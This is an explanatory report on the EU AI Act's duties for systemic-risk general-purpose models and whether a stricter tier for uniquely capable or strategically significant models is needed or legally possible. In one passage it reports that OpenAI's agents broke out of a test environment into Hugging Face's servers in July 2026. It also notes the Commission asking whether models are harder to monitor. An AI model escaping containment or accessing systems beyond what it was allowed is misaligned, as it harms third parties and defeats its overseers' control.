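# Extra obligations for uniquely capable or strategically significant AI models under the EU AI Act

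## What does the AI Act already require of the most capable models?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A shorter part covers the models these products run on, and its strictest rules apply to only one class, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" ("systemic-risk model").

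"Uniquely capable" and "strategically significant" are working terms for models that a regulator might want to single out, not categories in the Act. A uniquely capable model has a dangerous or important capability that no rival's available model has. A strategically significant model is one whose failure, misuse or withdrawal would seriously harm the Union because of who depends on it. A model can have one of these properties without the other. For example, the only model able to design a pathogen might have a few hundred users, while a model with quite ordinary abilities handles the paperwork of half of Europe's hospitals. The Act's stricter model duties apply to models that meet its test for systemic risk, and neither property alone is enough to trigger them. The test rests on three definitions.

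### General-purpose models, high-impact capabilities, systemic risk

All three appear in *Article 3*, a page of the online edition of the Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, maintains. A general-purpose AI model (point 63) "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A clear example is a language model that drafts contracts, writes software and translates, and that a bank and a schoolbook publisher each build into their own services. A model that only finds tumours in X-rays does not meet the definition, however well it does that task.

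The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant generality". One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles that guide interpretation but are not binding) gives a rough threshold of at least a billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, as quoted in Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a different rule of thumb, which is more than 10^23 arithmetic operations in training plus the ability to generate language.

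Point 63 also has an exception for models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. However, according to the European Commission's FAQ on its guidelines for model providers, a model that a firm uses only internally still counts as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The Act may therefore already cover a laboratory's strongest unreleased model, depending on how the laboratory uses it.

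High-impact capabilities (point 64) are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". For example, if the best models on record can find an unknown flaw in server software and write a working attack on it, a new model that does this equally well has high-impact capabilities. An older model that can only explain published flaws does not, at least in this field. The threshold rises as the best models improve. Because matching the best models is enough, a model that is more capable than all others gets the same legal label as one that has just caught up with four others at the top.

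A systemic risk (point 65) is specific to those high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the chain of firms building on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. If the attack-writing model were built into ten thousand products, a trick that gets past its safeguards in one would probably work in most of the others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among its examples of systemic risk.

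The Act's closest concept to strategic significance is "reach", but the texts differ somewhat on whether reach alone is enough for a model to present systemic risk. Point 65 ties reach to high-impact capabilities, which would exclude a widely used model with middling capabilities. Under *Recital 111*, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. The recital is not binding, but the Commission could cite it to argue that reach alone is enough.

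### The 10^25 presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* contains the classification rule. A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model in this class by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

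Capabilities are hard to measure before people use a model, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation for everything the developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as pre-training (the long first run over a mass of data), generating synthetic data (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning.

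An invented example shows why the word "cumulative" matters. A developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning:

8 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 = 10.5 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

Pre-training alone would have left the model a fifth below the threshold, but the total is just over it, so the presumption applies. Computation used later to answer customers appears not to count, since the recital refers to activities "prior to deployment". A model that gets much of its capability from long reasoning during use can therefore be more capable than its training figure suggests.

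A model that meets the compute threshold is presumed to fall under the extra obligations, but the Commission can also designate models below it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, the provider makes that case when it notifies the AI Office, which it must do within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the recital, providers can usually tell in advance because they have to book the computing power before a training run starts.

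Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities and describes the threshold as an initial one. Smith and colleagues report that in 2024 the Commission thought 10^25 FLOP captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is no longer among the most advanced models. The threshold is fixed while the definition in point 64 follows the frontier, so the two were bound to diverge. The presumption now catches models that no longer meet the definition, and their providers have to argue that it should not apply to them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

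### What providers must do

A provider, in the Act's sense, is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company has its seat. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties that all providers of general-purpose models share:

- technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities on request;
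- information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, good enough for them to understand its limits and meet their own legal duties;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs by rightsholders;
- a public summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model carries systemic risk.

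These duties cover disclosure and copyright, and none of them obliges a provider to make its model safe. That obligation comes from Article 55, which applies only to systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it applies in addition to Article 53 and Article 54, the rule on representatives for providers from outside the Union. Smith and colleagues set out the four duties in Article 55.

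First, the provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. As Smith and colleagues note, the Act neither defines adversarial testing nor names a benchmark. Second, the provider must assess and mitigate the systemic risks it finds. Third, it must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Fourth, it must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it, because no one's safeguards would apply to a stolen copy of a dangerous model.

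The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which Article 3 defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Harm to property is probably the closest fit for a break-in at another firm's servers, but the fit is not obvious. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as confirming that the companies had filed incident reports. She added that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

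In the same conversation, Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. Article 55, as Smith and colleagues quote it, requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it. The detailed commitments on outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed the Code might not have to use outside testers.

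Every provider of a model in this class owes the AI Office the same four duties, whether its model has just crossed 10^25 FLOP or can do what no other model can. However, words like "adequate" and "state of the art" leave some room to expect more of a stronger model.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and much of the practical detail is in the Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Providers can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance. Under both Article 53 and Article 55, a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

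The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers and correspond to Article 53, while Safety and Security is only for the few providers of systemic-risk models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Safety and Security chapter. Before release, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk, identifies and analyses the model's risks, and decides whether they are acceptable using criteria it has already set out in graded risk tiers. It may go ahead only if they are; otherwise it must restrict the model, add safeguards or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. The signatory also sends the AI Office a report on the model before launch. The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", such as two days for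 an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

The go/no-go rule is the strongest commitment in the whole arrangement. But the signatory writes the criteria, and the signatory applies them.

The Commission's current list of signatories to the code of practice has twenty-one companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign any of the code. TechInformed found no Chinese company among the first signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are still not on the list.

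Companies that do not sign the Code keep all their legal duties but lose some predictability. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code, and Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

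### Enforcement and fines

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the Commission's powers to do so began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Under Article 3, every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission, so the Commission makes the legal decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines.

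So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. According to press reports summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have since changed, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies for December or January. The same sources raised the research exception but thought the incidents could still count as a failure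 to assess risk. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the information requests.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. The objection seems fair, and more formal powers alone would not resolve it. The figure that decides whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP comes initially from the company that trained it.

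The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher cap when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine providers that intentionally or negligently breach the model duties, give false answers or no answer to a formal information request, refuse access for an evaluation, or fail to carry out measures it has requested. It must first share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

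Some secondary accounts wrongly give a figure of 7%. INNOQ's *Article 100*, a page in an unofficial online guide to the Act, gives €30 million or 7% for providers that withhold information, but Article 101 puts that conduct under the same 3% ceiling as the rest. The Act's 7% figure applies to prohibited practices, such as "nudification" apps, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) correctly reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% for these practices.

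### Four kinds of legal act

Whether the Commission could impose extra obligations for a particular model depends on which of four legal instruments it would need. A regulation of Parliament and Council is a law that binds directly throughout the Union, like the AI Act itself or the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026. A delegated act is a Commission measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of such a law within the limits the law sets, as Article 51(3) provides for the compute threshold. An implementing act is a Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for carrying out a law without changing it, such as the detailed procedure for fines under Article 101(6). An individual decision applies existing law to a named addressee or case, as when the Commission designates a single model as carrying systemic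 risk under Article 51(1)(b).

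## Why might one systemic-risk tier not be enough?

Before settling on one strict class of models for the Act, Parliament and Council negotiated in the autumn of 2023 over plans with up to three tiers. Many of the arguments from those weeks have come back in the debate over a further tier above the systemic-risk tier, with its own duties.

### The tiers of 2023

The Commission's original proposal dealt with AI systems and their uses. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for models (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, 2025).

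Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, disagreed about what those rules should look like. *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a Council note for the three-way talks with Parliament and the Commission, describes both starting positions. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for all "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

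In early October the Commission suggested a compromise between the two. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) reports that it proposed good practice such as documentation and testing for foundation models in general, with further obligations such as evaluation or third-party audits to be considered on top. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, then circulated a plan with three tiers, summarised in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Every foundation model would have transparency duties. "Very capable" foundation models, identified by training compute, would have additional ones. A separate tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many registered business or retail users. The plan thus made capability and reach separate grounds for stricter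 rules. These roughly match the working terms "uniquely capable" and "strategically significant", although a model could count as very capable without being the only one of its kind.

The Forum, an association of European AI organisations, rejected the compute test in a joint statement with three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha. They argued that training compute does not correlate with capability, that a fixed number would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. The first claim goes too far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to benchmark performance. The warning about constant updating has proved much more accurate.

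After the 24 October talks, Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules and accepted tiers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Two weeks later, the presidency proposed that the Commission alone supervise certain duties for foundation models, with the power to demand access to a model. The Commission would have had to use adversarial evaluations for "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

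Then France, Germany and Italy objected to the whole approach. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models. Mistral had complained about compliance costs. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, instead asked for requirements on foundation models. Another meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

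The presidency's compromise draft, dated the next day, had one strict class, which a model could enter in either of two ways. The law would presume high-impact capabilities if a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a significant market impact if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A cheap model with middling capabilities and 12,000 such users would have been in the strict class.

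The final Act kept the single class but changed how models qualify for it. The compute threshold fell by a factor of ten, to 10^25. The number of business users no longer puts a model in the class automatically and is now only a factor the Commission weighs when designating one. The Act also dropped compulsory outside testing and the separate tier for widely used systems. But it added adversarial testing for the top models, which was not among the November draft's duties for the strict class.

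Some groups outside the talks had wanted a different design for the strict class. Stanford CRFM proposed to base it on demonstrated impact on society, with indicators such as the number of paying customers or applications built on the model, and to let the AI Office change the threshold quickly. RCG, a think tank on global catastrophic risks, asked for a subset of "frontier models" with particularly stringent duties, defined at first by compute, which is fairly close to the systemic-risk tier.

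### What the 10^25 threshold now covers

Epoch AI estimates that at least 10^25 FLOP were used to train each of 33 publicly disclosed models. Another 22 were probably trained with less, but it cannot confidently rule them out. Its list ends around mid-2025 and does not count variants of the same base model separately, so 33 is best treated as a minimum.

The models on this list vary widely in training compute. Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection, is at the threshold with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, while xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times as much. Even models trained with equal compute can differ a lot in ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but Claude Sonnet 4 came out more than a year later and is much better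 at writing software. The small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o4-mini, are probably below the threshold.

These numbers are rough. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and when Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro were too high by that factor, the model would fall below the threshold. There is less doubt that the number of models above the threshold is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

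Supporters of a further tier can draw two arguments from this. First, if the AI Office supervises two hundred models under the same four duties, it will struggle to look hard at the five that matter most. Second, a single set of duties may be too light for the most dangerous model in the world or too heavy for a mid-sized developer. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, made a version of the second argument in 2023, writing that tiers let competitors to the major companies emerge "without onerous restrictions" (quoted by Stanford CRFM).

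The count shows that the present class has become too broad for its purpose. However, a higher threshold would also fix that, so the count alone doesn't show that the Act needs another class.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The other main argument for a further tier is based on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure, and Anthropic decided against a general release because attackers might misuse it. Instead, the company assembled Project Glasswing, a group of technology and security firms that would patch the flaws.

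EU institutions had to rely heavily on Anthropic for information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, along with the head of the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Virkkunen. The UK government's AI Security Institute, by contrast, published its own tests of the model within six days.

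Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, whose analysis the newsletter summarises, argued that the British institute had the expertise but relied on the developer's goodwill for access. He said the EU had binding law, including a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to deploy it in the EU market. He recommended combining the two, with a stronger scientific panel and more third-party evaluation. These changes would strengthen the regulator's capacity without requiring a new legal category of model.

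The episode is a weaker argument for a further tier than it first looks. The problem was access to a model that its developer had kept off the general market. A further tier that applied only to models on the market, as the present duties largely do, would have the same gap. The timing also weakens the argument, because the Commission could not yet enforce the model rules in April. Stan reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release.

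Mythos also had a rival within weeks, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. Farrell considered the new model comparably capable, and OpenAI planned to release it less restrictively. A regulator that had designated Mythos as uniquely capable might have had to withdraw the designation before any extra duty took effect, just as the danger was spreading. The episode does support giving the AI Office a right to examine an exceptional model early, whether or not the developer plans to sell it widely. Parliament and Council could create this right without adding a tier by attaching it to the existing systemic-risk class.

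### Raising the threshold instead

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, and it has been under pressure to do so since at least 2025. France and Germany want it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism that would let providers show that their models do not belong in the systemic-risk class. Providers can already contest the presumption of systemic risk, so a new mechanism would presumably have to be quicker or easier to use.

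In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief national governments that September, and it preferred to keep the question of updating the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules adaptable and making them legally predictable. If the threshold moves often, a company planning a training run a year ahead will find it harder to know which rules will apply when the run ends.

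Epoch AI's list gives an idea of what a higher threshold would do. It has numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models. At 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the Spanish draft of 2023, only two of those 25 would remain: Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. The other 23 would lose the presumption, including Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, the only models on the list from a company based in the EU. That probably explains some of the French interest. (Newer models would push the number above 10^26 back up, so the class would not stay that small.)

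Raising the threshold would be simple and would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, which answers the complaint that the class is too broad. But providers of models that fell below the new threshold would no longer have the Article 55 duties, unless the Commission designated those models individually. That may be acceptable for a model at the level of GPT-4, since much stronger models are now widely available. A higher threshold also would not address the complaint that the duties are too light, because providers of models at the top of the class, such as Grok-3, would have the same four duties as before.

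Meyers and colleagues argue that training compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk, because developers can now build strong specialised models at smaller scale, for instance through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. They want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute thresholds altogether. The same objection applies to a second threshold at, say, 10^27 FLOP, so a further tier would need a test based on something other than compute. Meyers and colleagues alone are responsible for the paper, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the result, were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project.

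### The case for leaving the Act as it is

Virkkunen has defended the existing Act as the way to keep insufficiently tested models off the market. In October 2026 she warned that competition between AI companies was so intense that some might release products without enough testing, and that some developers had been unable to control their own services (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*). The steps she described all use powers the Commission already has. The Commission had sent safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including some from China, and copyright questions to about twenty. The requests came with guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

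Her account suggests that the Commission can already treat the strongest models differently by choosing which companies to question first and how hard to press them. The loose wording of Article 55 makes this easier. This approach is faster and takes less effort than passing a new law, but a company may refuse anything that goes beyond the text, and a later Commission may ask for less.

Virkkunen also said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them well takes a lot of talent, expertise and time. This is a reason not to add a further tier, though she may not have intended it as one. The AI Office would have to distinguish the very best models from other excellent ones reliably enough to impose different duties on them. If it struggles to evaluate models at all, a finer classification would cause disputes before it improved safety.

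The cost of another class is harder to judge. The European AI Forum warned in 2023 that additional requirements would raise operating costs and delay products. Stanford CRFM could not confidently estimate the cost of the duties in its proposed upper tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such models. That seems right for a tier that covers only a few very rich laboratories, and it weakens the argument that further duties would hold back European developers. Uncertainty would still burden a company just below the threshold, which might not know which rules would apply to its next model.

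Legislators did not add a tier when they reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus in May 2026, about a month after the Mythos announcement. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), the agreement delayed the rules for high-risk systems and strengthened the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The negotiations were already far advanced by April, though, so this is weak evidence of what Parliament and Council would do with a new proposal.

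### Positions in late 2026

Since then, political concern about frontier models has grown, but there is still no agreement on a further tier. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed calls from AI executives "to pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) quotes her as saying that models in development would allow "hacking on a level we never thought possible". But the measures she announced were talks with the main laboratories and joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation, verification and early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) describes her response to the hacking threat as "partnerships and a meeting".

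In the same speech she said that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from the year before, when the Commission treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In October, Virkkunen instead called it most important to speed up work on European base models, so that the Union would not depend on American and Chinese ones. If Europe does build its economy on foreign models, the case for special duties based on dependence becomes stronger, and those duties would fall mostly on companies outside the Union. Some observers doubt how much influence the EU has over these companies. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports mixed reactions among MEPs to von der Leyen's plans, with sceptics pointing out that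 most leading developers are based elsewhere.

MEPs debated the subject on 22 October. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace. Sergey Lagodinsky, also from Germany, wanted a binding "AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had helped negotiate the Omnibus, replied that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. Other speakers cared more about liability and criticised the Commission for withdrawing a directive that would have helped victims of AI systems claim compensation.

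The split only partly followed left-right lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. Of the ideas Soares reports, this comes closest to a duty a further tier might contain, but Voss wanted it at international level. On 12 November Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133 that also called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* lists the resolution's other requests, which include European AI tools for the EU institutions and an "AI observatory" within Parliament, but not a stricter class of models under the AI Act.

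## Can the Commission add obligations without a new law?

Until legislators agree on a further tier, extra duties for the strongest models would have to come from the Commission's existing powers. The Commission can change which models are in the systemic-risk class, require more documentation from providers, and demand specific measures from a single provider, but it cannot add to the four duties in Article 55.

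The reason is in Article 97, which lists every provision that allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts. In the current version, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only entries that concern general-purpose models are Articles 51(3), 52(4), 53(5) and 53(6), so Article 55 is not included.

### Thresholds, criteria and documentation

The Commission holds these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either institution can revoke them at any time. A new delegated act doesn't need a vote in favour, but it takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, a period either can extend to six.

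Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators that show high-impact capabilities. If it lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, many providers would take on the Article 55 duties for the first time, but these are the same four duties that apply to all providers of models with systemic risk. Adding a second threshold of 10^27 FLOP to Article 51 would not create extra duties for models above it, because no provision of the Act attaches duties to such a threshold.

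Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate individual models. For example, it could refine the present count of registered business users by giving more weight to hospitals or electricity grid operators. This is probably as close as the Commission can come to recognising strategic significance on its own. It's less clear that it could add an entirely new criterion, since "updating" suggests changing the existing ones. Any criterion would also have to help determine whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Article 51 sets that test, so the Commission cannot change it by amending an annex.

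The Commission comes closest to being able to add duties through its powers over documentation. Annex XI lists what a model's technical documentation must contain, and Annex XII lists what providers must tell companies that build on the model. The Commission can amend both lists as technology develops under Article 53(6), and it can set methods for measuring things like training compute and energy use under Article 53(5). Annex XI has a separate part for systemic-risk models, which requires evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. The Commission could add to this part, for instance by requiring a record of every test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It might also try to require some records only from providers of models above a higher compute threshold, although a provider could object that only legislators can create a new subclass.

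Still, a duty to document tests does not require providers to run any. A provider that has never let outsiders test its model could truthfully write "none" in the relevant field.

The Commission did not plan to use all of these powers soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February, seen by the news service MLex. The top priority was an implementing act on procedures for enforcing the model rules, including safeguards and fines. The priority list also included a review of the compute threshold. Systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice had lower priority, and the note left open whether the Commission would still act on them in 2026. If "systemic-risk criteria" refers to Annex XIII, as seems likely, the power that matters most for strategically significant models was among the lower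 priorities.

### What Article 290 reserves for legislators

The Act's delegated powers rest on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets Parliament and the Council delegate power over "non-essential elements" of a law if the law itself defines the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. They must settle the essential elements themselves.

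The leading judgment on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012). The Council had a power to adopt additional measures on border surveillance, and in 2010 it used this power to write rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules allowed border guards to stop and search ships, seize them, and take the people on board to a country outside the Union. Parliament sued, and the Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision. The case arose under an older procedure, but the same principle applies under Article 290.

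The Court reasoned that deciding what powers border guards should have meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature. The powers also interfered so seriously with the fundamental rights of the people on the ships that the legislature had to be involved. The Court added that judges decide what is essential, using objective factors, so legislators cannot make an element non-essential just by calling it that.

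A requirement to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model would almost certainly be essential under this test. Adopting it would mean weighing safety against innovation and commercial freedom, and the requirement would let an authority keep a product off the market before anyone had shown that it was harmful. The argument from fundamental rights is weaker than in the Frontex case, because EU law protects a company's freedom to do business less than a person's liberty. But the need to weigh safety against innovation and commercial freedom would probably be enough on its own.

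Many smaller additions are probably non-essential. If the Act had let the Commission specify how often providers must repeat their evaluations, or what "adequate" cybersecurity involves, the courts would have had little reason to object. Legislators did not include such a power for Article 55. Parliament and the Council could allow modest additions by extending the short list in Article 97, but the Treaty would still prevent the Commission from adding a whole new tier.

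The Court of Justice can annul even an act that stays within the list if the Commission uses the wrong form. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14, 2016), the Commission had a power to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the priorities of a fund for transport, energy and telecoms networks. It used that power to add a new part to an annex of the law that set up the fund. The Court annulled the measure because a power to supplement a law is different from a power to amend it. When the Commission supplements a law, it fills in details the law leaves open, and it must do so in a separate act. It may change the law's text only if it has a power to amend.

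The AI Act's rules on models use both kinds of power, sometimes in the same sentence, so a court could strike down even a sensible rule if the Commission put it in the wrong document. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can *amend* the compute threshold, which means replacing the number in the Act. It can only *supplement* the benchmarks, so it would have to put a new test for cyber capabilities in a separate act. Article 53(5) lets it "detail" measurement methods, the same verb as in the networks case, while Article 53(6) lets it amend the annexes.

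The Commission's choice of benchmark could also be challenged in court. Dyson, the vacuum cleaner maker, challenged EU energy labelling rules because the tests behind the labels used an empty dust container. The law required labels to show buyers how much energy a product consumed during use. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that this requirement was an essential element which the Commission could not disregard (C-44/16 P), and in 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the labelling rules. A benchmark that tested AI models without the software tools and reasoning time they have in real use would be open to a similar complaint.

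### Codes, common rules and the supervisory fee judgments

Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the Union. The Digital Omnibus removed this power by replacing Article 56(6), though some lists of the Commission's powers still include it, such as the Portuguese government page *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and following one does not create a presumption of compliance with the law. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, monitors how well it works, and publishes the result.

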